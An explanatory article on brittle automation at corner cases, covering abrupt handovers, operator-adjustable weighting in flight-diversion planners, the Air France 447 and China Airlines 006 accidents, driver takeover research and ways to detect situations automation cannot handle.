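# Brittle automation at corner cases: abrupt handover and operator-adjustable weighting

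## What brittle automation is and what adjustable weighting changes

Brittle automation works well in the conditions its designers planned for and fails sharply outside them. When they fail, some systems switch off and return control to a person who was not steering, while others carry on and produce a bad answer. Operator-adjustable weighting is a partial remedy in which the person in charge changes how much each consideration counts and the automation recomputes its answer. Researchers have studied it mainly in aviation and in the control of unmanned vehicles, with a few dozen participants at most.

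Suppose a passenger falls critically ill on an airliner and the captain has to land before reaching the destination. The airline's dispatcher on the ground, who shares responsibility for the flight, uses a planning program to rank the three airports within reach. The program scores each airport on flying time, medical care and weather.

| Airport | Flying time | Nearest hospital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
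| A | 15 minutes | Small emergency department | Clear |
| B | 35 minutes | Specialist heart unit | Clear |
| C | 30 minutes | Specialist heart unit | Thunderstorms near the approach |

The designers gave flying time the most weight, which is sensible for many emergencies, so the program ranks A first. If the passenger is bleeding from a deep cut, A is the right answer, because the passenger needs treatment quickly and a small emergency department can close a wound. The dispatcher agrees with the ranking and passes it to the captain.

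Suppose the passenger has a heart attack, and a doctor on board judges that reaching a heart unit justifies twenty more minutes in the air. The program still ranks A first. If its weights are fixed, the dispatcher can only set the list aside and plan alone. She looks up hospitals, checks runways, works out fuel and a route, and guesses where the thunderstorms near C will be in half an hour, while her other flights wait.

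With adjustable weights, she raises medical care above flying time and asks again. The program rescores all three airports and ranks B first. C has the same kind of hospital and is five minutes closer, but the program still counts the weather against it, so she didn't have to remember to check the weather herself. Much of the value of the adjustment is that she could change one priority and keep the rest of the program's work.

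*Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) describes plans for NASA's diversion planner, which balances safety, time, medical care, convenience and maintenance. It lists a passenger's heart attack and a passenger's laceration as separate situations.

### The terms

Automation is any machine or program that does work a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot that holds altitude or a program that ranks airports. The operator is the person responsible for supervising it. In the diversion, the operator is the dispatcher. In other settings, it is a pilot, a driver, a remote assistant, a clinician, or a patient with an insulin pump.

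A corner case is a situation that the design did not provide for, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. For example, heart attacks and small hospitals are both common, but a problem arises when the patient needs a large hospital and the nearest airport has only a small one. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, gives the example of self-driving cars, which have had significant problems when a police officer or flagman directs traffic by hand.

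Battiste and colleagues trace such failures to two sources. Sometimes the engineers knew about a condition but could not find a way to handle it, in which case the manual typically tells the operator to take control. Their example is the autopilot that shut off on Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In other cases the engineers never foresaw the condition, so there may be no instruction or alarm. The heart attack is one of these cases. The program does not detect that its ranking suits a different patient, so the dispatcher has to notice.

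A handover is the transfer of control from the automation to a person, as when an autopilot disconnects and the pilot takes the controls. It is abrupt when the person has little warning or preparation. That person tends to lack situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A dispatcher with good situation awareness knows that the storm is drifting towards C, that it may close the approach, and that the aircraft would arrive at about the same time. A pilot who has spent three hours watching an autopilot may know much less about his own aircraft. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop".

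The planner's objective function is the formula it uses to score the options. In the simplest version, it multiplies each airport's rating on each factor by that factor's weight and adds up the results. A weight is the number that sets how much a factor counts; the dispatcher raised the weight on medical care. A constraint is a limit that an option must meet to be considered. The planner excludes an airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft, even if it has the best heart unit in the country.

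Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, attribute a planner's brittleness to this formula. Designers choose the measurable factors and fix their weights in advance, and nothing else affects the plan. Adjustable weighting lets the operator correct a wrong weight but not add a missing factor. NASA built its first landing planner for damaged and burning aircraft, with time and safety as the main considerations, and Lachter and colleagues list medical facilities among the criteria added only in its successor. A dispatcher using the first planner when a passenger had a heart attack would have had no medical weight to raise.

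*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a subtler gap. For a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program searched for a route free of turbulence and precipitation and found one between two large thunderstorm cells. It treated the weather forecast as fact, but Texas thunderstorms are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together across the route. The program accounted for turbulence and precipitation but not for uncertainty in the forecast, so a pilot could ask for smoother air and still get a route that depended on the forecast being right.

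### Four ways to intervene

Changing the weights is one of four ways an operator can correct a bad answer. Designers need to distinguish the four because each fixes a different fault.

The dispatcher can change an input by correcting or adding a fact. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, point out that in a medical diversion the pilot may know more about the hospitals around an airport than the automation has in its databases. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, gives the example of a person telling the system that one of the alternatives has poor emergency medical response. In the diversion, the dispatcher might learn by telephone that the heart unit near B has closed for the night. She then corrects the program's incorrect information about B without changing her priorities.

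The operator can change the weights, which alters how much each factor counts without changing the facts. Battiste and colleagues describe an operator who decides that arrival time matters more than the services available at the airport and asks for new recommendations on that basis. In a military example from Clare and colleagues, an operator supervising several unmanned vehicles has orders to search for new targets and track those already found, then receives new orders to destroy all hostile targets at once. The map and the vehicles have not changed, but a schedule that was good under the old orders may be poor under the new ones.

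Adjusting a constraint is similar to adjusting a weight. Pilots in the study by Layton and colleagues could set the destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer then looked for the shortest route within those limits. On the Cheyenne flight, limits of "none" produced the route between the storm cells, and limits of "light" produced a route farther west. A constraint excludes any route that exceeds it, however good the route is on other factors. A weight would let a pilot accept a little more turbulence in exchange for saving a lot of fuel.

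The operator can also edit the finished plan. Layton and colleagues let pilots sketch a route point by point on a map while the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that proposed plans even when no plan could satisfy every constraint. The user picked the best one and repaired it by hand. Editing works for a local objection, such as when a dispatcher accepts B but wants the aircraft to approach it from the south, but it doesn't fix the cause of the objection. The next recalculation may also erase the edit unless the designers have made the planner preserve it.

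The operator's last resort is to take over control, as in Shively's example of a pilot who takes the stick and flies the aircraft. The operator then does the whole task, which requires the situation awareness that supervising automation tends to erode. If this happens without warning, it is an abrupt handover.

Confusing priorities with facts causes problems. Suppose the program lets the dispatcher adjust weights but not correct facts. She knows that the heart unit near B has closed, so she lowers the weight on medical care until B drops down the list. This ranks B correctly, but medical care now counts for less at every airport, and A, with its small emergency department, returns to the top. An operator who cannot change the weights can just as easily make the opposite mistake and enter a false closure at an airport she merely dislikes.

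A what-if query lets the operator see the effect of a new fact, weight or route before committing to it. In Clare and colleagues' simulator, operators could drag an unassigned task into the schedule, and the planner would try to build a new schedule around it and show the result beside the old one. Sometimes the planner could not fit the task in because there were too few vehicles, which was also useful to know.

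### Where the idea came from

The problem of brittle automation predates adjustable weighting. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, reported to NASA's Ames Research Center on a project to design planning aids that pilots and computers would use together. The reasoning behind the project, as Smith, McCoy and colleagues put it in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, was that the knowledge in a problem-solving program is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) added in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that designers cannot anticipate every scenario that will arise once people use the system.

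Their answer was to build "cooperative" systems, in which the person keeps contributing to the solution. Layton and colleagues' design goals already included an interface that would let a person easily communicate the trade-offs she wanted among competing goals. However, the program they tested offered limits and sketches but no weights.

Adjustable weights became prominent in work on unmanned vehicles. Military planners wanted one person to supervise several vehicles at once, so an algorithm had to do the scheduling. In an earlier experiment reviewed by Clare and colleagues, Forest and colleagues let six people adjust the weights on five factors, including risk, distance and mission time, while planning a mission for several aircraft. The planning took place before the mission, with searches of 20 to 30 seconds and up to 15 minutes for the whole plan. Around 2010, in the MIT thesis *Dynamic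 human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, Clare studied the harder problem of letting the operator change the objective function while the vehicles are moving.

Clare and colleagues also considered an alternative, Miller and colleagues' Playbook, which gave the operator a menu of ready-made plays for common tasks. They thought it might be too limiting for fast-changing missions because the operator could only choose from the designers' plays, without being able to tell the planner what she wanted. NASA later combined the two ideas in plays that load a stored set of weights, which the operator can then change.

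NASA's human-autonomy teaming project began with the question of whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. According to Battiste and colleagues, experts at an early meeting repeatedly objected that one pilot would have too much to do and no backup. The proposed solutions were more automation on board and help from people elsewhere, so the researchers built a ground station from which someone like a dispatcher could support a flight in trouble. They added the planner for damaged aircraft to the station and, later, the broader diversion planner.

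That later planner already had adjustable weights, but as the team added automation, the pilots and dispatchers who tried the station said they distrusted it and were unsure why it recommended what it did. One of them could not tell whether the planner prioritized weather, distance or time. Adjustable weights are of limited use to someone who cannot see how the current weights affect the planner's recommendations.

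The researchers looked for a model of good teamwork and found one in their own industry. Airlines had developed crew resource management, a body of training in how crews share information and decisions, after accidents in which the crew was at fault. One that Shively and colleagues mention is the loss of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, whose crew became preoccupied with a faulty landing gear indicator. From this training the project drew three principles, which Brandt, Russell and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, set out to test:

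- Two-way communication: the operator can question the automation, give it information and propose alternatives, and the automation can return options, reasons and a level of confidence.
- Visible reasoning, which NASA calls transparency: the operator can see, in familiar terms, what lies behind a recommendation.
- Direction by the operator: the operator decides which tasks to delegate and keeps responsibility for the final decision.

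Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, presented the same three to a NATO working group. By 2021 he had added shared situation awareness and "meaningful human control", by which he meant more than being able to "hit the red button".

Adjustable weights fall under the first principle and depend on the second. The third principle governs who may act on the result, and it allows standing instructions. For example, Shively and colleagues describe a "working agreement" under which the automation may follow a route by itself but must alert the operator and ask whether to proceed if it detects a possible hazard.

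Lachter and colleagues noted that two-way communication may not suit urgent situations, since weighing options together takes time. They noted that it also may not suit automation without a clear internal structure, such as neural networks. A neural network also contains numbers called weights, but training sets these, often by the million, and no single one represents medical care or flying time. The dispatcher can adjust the weighting only in a planner whose designers gave each factor its own named weight.

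## Finding the situations the automation cannot handle

Before choosing a remedy, a designer has to find out where the automation fails and what the operator will see when it does. Changing the weights would have fixed the dispatcher's planner, but it would not help a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

### How automation fails at a corner case

Some failures are shut-offs that engineers planned for conditions they could not solve. When a monitor detects such a condition, the automation disengages and an alarm sounds. The operator can hardly miss the disengagement, but she may not learn the reason for it. Engineers sometimes solve one of these conditions, so the automation no longer has to shut off. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports an example from Mike Carriker, a chief pilot at Boeing, in which the 787's autopilot stays engaged even if both engines fail. It draws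 power from a small emergency turbine in the airflow while the engine controls attempt a restart.

Automation has no monitor for a condition that nobody foresaw. It processes the strange input like any other and usually produces a confident wrong answer. Mary Cummings, who worked with Clare on the unmanned-vehicle scheduler, gave an example in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a workshop record. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a computer-vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. The system picks the best match among its categories, which don't include a stop sign with tape on it. A car relying on that reading would drive on without an alarm. The tampering was deliberate, so the example shows what the failure looks like but is little evidence of how often cars misread signs.

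The planner gives a wrong answer when it lacks a fact, such as the closure of the heart unit near B, or when its priorities no longer fit the situation, as in the heart-attack case. In both cases it raises no alarm and its list looks normal. A designer can tell the two causes apart by asking whether correcting a fact or changing a weight would fix the answer.

Silent compensation takes longer to develop. As a disturbance grows, the controller corrects harder, so the operator still sees a steady machine. But every controller has a largest correction it can apply, and once the disturbance exceeds what that can counter, the controller can no longer hold the machine steady. If the automation disengages at that point, the operator receives a machine that is already going out of control.

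Real accidents tend to mix these mechanisms. At a forum that Rosenkrans covered, David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, said that automation makes a system look simple even as its parts depend more and more on one another. In his words, "everything looks simple and runs super smooth until it doesn't". The crew then has to keep up with a cascade of events without knowing which instruments to trust.

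### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation office, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

An airliner's computers calculate airspeed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by a forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe, with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each with its own speed calculation. Heaters keep them clear of ice, but at high altitude a dense cloud of ice crystals can fill a tube faster than the heater and drain holes can empty it. The calculated speed then drops far below the true speed. BEA notes that such a blockage generally clears within a minute or two.

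Three probes are a good defence against one bad probe, but ice crystals can block several at once. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers cannot determine which is right, so they reject both. A monitor also trips if the speed the computers are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The autopilot, too, needs at least two valid sets of air data.

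The engineers had foreseen that several probes might ice up, and they designed part of the automation to switch off when that happened. The autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnect. The aircraft also changes its control law, the rule by which computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft within limits, including a limit on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. Under the "alternate law" that took over that night, the computers no longer prevented a stall, and the pilots had only a warning.

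The captain had left for his rest period at about 2:00, and two copilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet.

| Time | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and then autothrust disconnect. Within seconds the left speed display falls from about 275 to 60 knots, and the control law changes. | The flying pilot announces that he has the controls. He steers left against a roll and raises the nose. |
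| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law. |
| About 2:10:36 | The left speed display is valid again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing. | The monitoring pilot has told his colleague several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | The flying pilot selects maximum thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
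| About 2:11:42 | The speeds become invalid again and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. | |

The first disturbance in the speeds came at about 2:10:04, and the monitors disconnected the autopilot a second later. The central display showed the crew that they had lost the autopilot and autothrust and that the control law had changed, but not that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could lead a crew to fear that they were flying too fast.

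Both pilots noticed the missing speeds within about ten seconds, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a set of slides on the final report, lists this failure to connect the missing speeds with the procedure among the events that led to the crash. The pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator some months before, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed without a flood of messages. In the real event, an alert tone also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the lasting stall warning.

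One part of the automation, the flight director, came back by itself. It is a pair of green crossbars on the pilot's main display that show which way to steer. The bars vanished when the air data became invalid and returned when two sources agreed again, whereas the autopilot and autothrust stayed off until someone pressed a button. At about 2:10:47, the bars returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and they indicated a slight nose-up correction. The stall warning sounded four seconds later. BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the bars, but it cannot prove it. The blocked probes had therefore caused a visible disengagement and, within a minute, wrong guidance from the flight director, which was still switched on.

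The stall warning also had a corner case. It stopped at about 2:11:42, when the measured speeds became invalid, although the angle of attack was more than 40 degrees and the aircraft was deep in a stall. About half a minute later, the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again, and the warning restarted. BEA found that these stops and starts further confused the captain's analysis.

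This does not make the design the only cause. BEA regarded the pilots' surprise as normal for any crew, but called their first nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive and found the persistence of those inputs harder to explain. Under alternate law, the aircraft would have held practically level flight without any pitch input. Other crews had lost their speed indications in cruise before, and the investigators who studied those events found that misunderstanding was common. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. A designer who counted only the flights that ended safely would have missed these misunderstandings.

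### An autopilot that hid the problem

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) documents a case of silent compensation. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. At about 10:11, engine 4, the outermost on the right wing, failed to speed up with the other three. It flamed out about a minute and a half later.

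With full thrust on the left and almost none on the far right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level with the panels on the wings that control roll, turning the pilots' control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9 degrees.

At 10:12:30, the wheel was at about 7 degrees, or 31% of the autopilot's authority. By 10:13:10, it had reached about 20 degrees, or 87%. The aircraft was still banked about 3 degrees to the left, and its heading had barely changed. The wheel reached its limit at 10:13:43 while the airspeed continued to fall. The aircraft then rolled slowly to the right, passing through level at 10:13:58 and reaching 23 degrees of right bank at 10:14:33.

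The captain was watching the airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already banked 64 degrees to the right. It rolled all the way over and lost more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had come out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large parts of the tail had broken off.

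The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments properly, with his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual called for trimming the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot after an engine failure, and he had more than three minutes to do so. The judgement of the captain is fair, but the report also gives designers reason to examine the cockpit. Apart from airspeed, only the position of the control wheel showed the problem growing. The captain did not include the wheel in his regular instrument scan, and his hands were not on it. The investigators wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

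The missing information was simple to measure. An alert set at 80% of the autopilot's authority would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He might not have acted on the alert, since the crew of Air France 447 did not respond to a stall warning that lasted 54 seconds.

### Why the list is never complete

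Each accident adds an entry to the list of known corner cases, but the list is unlikely ever to be complete. NASA's later ground station had 13 plays for named events, according to Battiste and colleagues, and a larger team could have written more. The Good-Turing estimate, from statistics, gives a rough idea of how much such a list leaves out. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

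Suppose a company runs automated shuttles and has a log of 1,000 occasions on which a person had to step in. Its engineers sort the entries by type. Blocked lanes and parked delivery vans turn up again and again, but 40 entries are of a type that appears only once in the whole log. One is a horse on the road, and another is a street flooded by a burst main. The estimated chance that the next intervention will be of a new type is

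number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of interventions = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%.

Of the 1,000 entries in the log, 40 are the only one of their type. If every entry was equally likely to come last, there was a 4% chance that the last one would be of a type not already in the log. The chance that the next entry will be of a new type is nearly the same.

The company should therefore expect up to 40 of its next 1,000 interventions to be of a type its engineers have never seen. They can fix the horse and the flooded street, but new types that appear only once will replace them in the log. The share of new types among interventions falls as the log grows, but slowly when there are very many rare types.

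The estimate rests on assumptions that practice often breaks:

- The next interventions come from the same conditions as the logged ones. A new city, a winter or a software update changes the mixture, and the 4% no longer applies.
- The interventions are independent of one another. If one storm caused 200 entries, the log contains less information than its length suggests.
- The engineers sort consistently. If they split "animal on the road" into horses, cows and deer, they create more single entries and raise the estimate.
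- The log is complete. A confident wrong answer that nobody noticed led to no intervention, so it left no entry.

The figure is also a share of interventions, so its practical meaning depends on how often people intervene. If people intervene once every 500 trips, 4% means a new type about every 12,500 trips. The figure measures only frequency, so a new type that delays a passenger by two minutes counts the same as one that kills her.

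### How to search

The easiest way to begin is to write down the assumptions the automation depends on, covering the sensors, the stored data, the limits of control and the priorities. For each assumption, the designer asks what could make it false and whether anything in the system would detect the change.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Does the automation detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least two speed measurements agree | Ice crystals block several probes | Yes, and the autopilot disconnects |
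| The autopilot can hold the wings level without the rudder | An outer engine fails and the aircraft slows down | No |
| The hospital database is up to date | A heart unit closes for the night | No |
| Flying time matters most in a medical diversion | The passenger has a heart attack | No |

Situations marked "no" in the last column are more urgent than those marked "yes", because the operator will get no alarm. They may also be easy to fix, as with the position of the control wheel.

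Intervention logs show which assumptions fail in practice, and they are most useful when they include incidents that ended well. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that roughly 20% of normal commercial flights have some technical malfunction, which the pilots typically handle as part of routine work. Accident statistics leave these successes out. Before China Airlines 006, the aircraft's engine 4 had lost thrust at high altitude on 15 and 18 February, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and flew on. The logbook recorded the engine fault, and mechanics worked on it, but the entries did not include how much control the autopilot had applied to keep the wings level. Logs of automated systems should therefore record how close the automation came to its limits, even when nobody intervened.

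Simulation can then produce combinations that have not yet occurred. Varying one condition at a time is a poor way to find corner cases, because ordinary conditions often cause trouble only together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. For those ten conditions, engineers can cover every pair of settings in about 15 well-chosen runs, then search more densely around any run in which a margin became small. Testing pairs can still miss failures that need more than two conditions, such as the China Airlines upset, which needed a dead outer engine, falling airspeed, an autopilot without rudder control and a captain looking elsewhere.

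Simulators also reproduce machines better than they reproduce pilots' reactions. BEA pointed out that pilots in training more or less know which failure is coming, so the exercise leaves out the shock. Flight tests, however, are hard to extend to rare situations. When asked about a "recovery button" that would rescue an aircraft from any loss of control, Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot quoted by Rosenkrans, said that flight-testing it in all the fringe cases would be very difficult.

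Experienced operators know about cases that were never logged, because they dealt with them before anything went wrong. A designer can ask when they switch the automation off early, which of its answers they always check, and what they do that the manual doesn't mention. Cummings's scheme in the National Academies record can help the designer decide which tasks to ask about most closely. She ranks tasks from basic skills through rules and knowledge to expertise, and argues that automation becomes harder to build towards the expert end, especially when uncertainty is high. In a diversion, for example, calculating fuel is easier to automate than judging whether a sick passenger can bear another twenty minutes. Interviews are limited because people can report only what they noticed, and the China Airlines captain had not noticed the wheel.

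### Testing whether the system detects its own limits

The search will miss some cases, so it matters whether the automation can detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for. In the talk that Aerospace America reported, Pritchett said that most autonomy cannot do this and request help, which she called a core design failure. She said the supervisor then has to sit and wait for something to happen, which people do poorly. The article gives no error rates, so her claim is an expert's judgement of the field and doesn't show how well any particular detector works.

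In conventional automation, engineers can turn each written assumption into a monitor, for example by comparing the speeds with one another or the wheel's position with its limit. A learned system, such as a neural network that recognises road signs, has no written list of assumptions to monitor. Its confidence score does not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs, because it measures how much better an input matches one known category than the others, and an unfamiliar object can still resemble one category much more than the rest. Engineers therefore add a separate check, which may measure how far an input lies from the training data, compare several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning, or compare the system's predictions with what happened next.

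A detector of unfamiliar situations can miss one or raise a false alarm in a familiar situation, and moving its threshold trades one error for the other. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which can be far too high in operation.

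Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of corner cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary situations. If one situation in 1,000 is a corner case, then 100,000 situations include 100 corner cases, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 ordinary situations. Only about one alarm in 57 is real, and an operator who has checked fifty false ones may well dismiss the next. To make about half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to set a stricter threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1%, and the detector would then probably miss many more corner cases.

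A useful test therefore reports both error rates at the threshold the system will use in service. It includes conditions that the engineers kept out of the training data and reports the miss rate for each, because an average can hide the fact that a detector always finds fog but never finds a flagman. It also measures how much time is left when the alarm sounds and what the operator learns from it. The A330's monitors would have scored well on speed and accuracy, but the crew still had to work out what had gone wrong.

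Even an excellent detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped the dispatcher, because her passenger, airports and weather were all of a familiar kind and only the priorities were wrong. The planner can instead recompute the ranking under several plausible sets of weights and alert her if a different airport comes first. In the heart-attack case, this would show that A leads only while flying time outweighs medical care, so she needs to decide which matters more.

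## Choosing between handover, safe stop, a question and an adjustment

After listing the assumptions that can fail, a designer has to decide what the automation should do when each one fails. It can carry on with whatever still works, hand control to a person, stop, ask the operator for a fact, or accept new weights and recompute. Researchers know most about handover, and their findings are a reason to consider the alternatives carefully.

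### What an abrupt handover demands

A person who suddenly receives control has to notice that something has changed, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. To act, a driver may first have to put down a phone and get their hands and feet back to the controls.

Researchers who study automated driving measure takeover time, which runs from the warning, or from the event itself if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.45 seconds, and individual drivers differ more.

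Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment near the fast end, people braked for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. People take longer when they have more time, and an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found an average of 1.14 seconds with three-second warnings and 3.04 seconds with seven-second warnings. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of an emergency, and in some experiments the fast responses included dangerously hard braking or steering.

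Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
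| A warning with sound instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.

A designer can't just add a margin to 2.72 seconds, because crashes come from the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot determine a safe time budget from their data. The averages also make drivers look faster than they are, because studies usually left out anyone who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Of two older reviews, one described less than 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other described 10 seconds as adequate.

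At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 300 metres during a 10-second warning, so it has to identify the problem at least that far ahead. It can do this for the end of a motorway, which is on the map. If a crate falls off a lorry 80 metres in front, the driver has 2.7 seconds, which is about the average time needed to take over, so none is left for braking.

Takeover time is also a poor measure of understanding, since a driver can grab the wheel before she has worked out why the alarm went off. The pilots of Air France 447 quickly noticed that their airspeed readings were missing but never called for the right procedure.

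### Loss of awareness under automation

Good automation may make the problem worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As automation takes on more of a task, people and machine together perform better in normal operation but worse when the automation fails.

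Their evidence is a meta-analysis the team published in 2014, covering 18 experiments that each compared a more automated version of a task with a less automated one. More automation went with better routine performance and, on the whole, less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer recovery. The amount of automation had a rank correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and, across nine studies, −0.34 with performance after a breakdown (1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated).

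The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that made this change, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of them measured recovery, so the result is much weaker than it looks. Participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. The distinction would matter a great deal to anyone designing a diversion planner, because the program could either display hospitals and weather or pick the airport itself.

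Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern holds for professionals doing complicated work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews ran realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results may not scale up at all.

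Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation helped crews through procedures and kept working, and the "failure" was a valve that did not close. They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, had only eight crews in each condition, and measured awareness by asking crews which readings mattered but not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt fitted the lumberjack pattern.

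The objection about the valve is sound, because a crew whose automation still works is in a different position from a crew whose automation has just failed. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Driving research is also unsettled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. A designer should expect some loss of awareness and measure it with her own operators, because nobody can yet predict its size.

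### Autopilot in the last second

In 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings sounded just before most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. Fortune (2022) reported that the 16 crashes caused 15 injuries and one death.

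Less than a second is too little time for a driver to take over. But these figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often a late disengagement ends well. They also don't show that disengaging caused the collisions, since the car was probably already too close for the driver to do much.

A later NHTSA report from the same investigation shows that many drivers had had time earlier. For 109 crashes, investigators estimated how long the hazard had been visible:

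| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Yet in 82% of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Autopilot kept driving towards the hazard while the driver did nothing, and disengaged only at the end. A company should therefore record when the hazard first became visible and when the driver first reacted, as well as the moment of disengagement.

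### The case for each response

If people handle sudden handovers badly, engineers can extend the automation until handovers are rare. Boeing did this when it kept the 787's autopilot engaged after a double engine failure.

Supporters also answer the lumberjack effect by arguing that fewer handovers can make a system safer even if operators get worse at handling them. If a system hands over 100 times a year and people mishandle 2% of the handovers, two go wrong. If better engineering cuts the number to 10 and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of them, only one goes wrong.

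The sum leaves out confident wrong answers, which never trigger a handover. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a machine's ability to cope alone from its freedom to act alone, and warns of over-trust when the freedom exceeds the ability. Extending the automation lets it handle more cases, but it will still have limits. The extension is worthwhile for common failures, but the rare ones that remain need another response.

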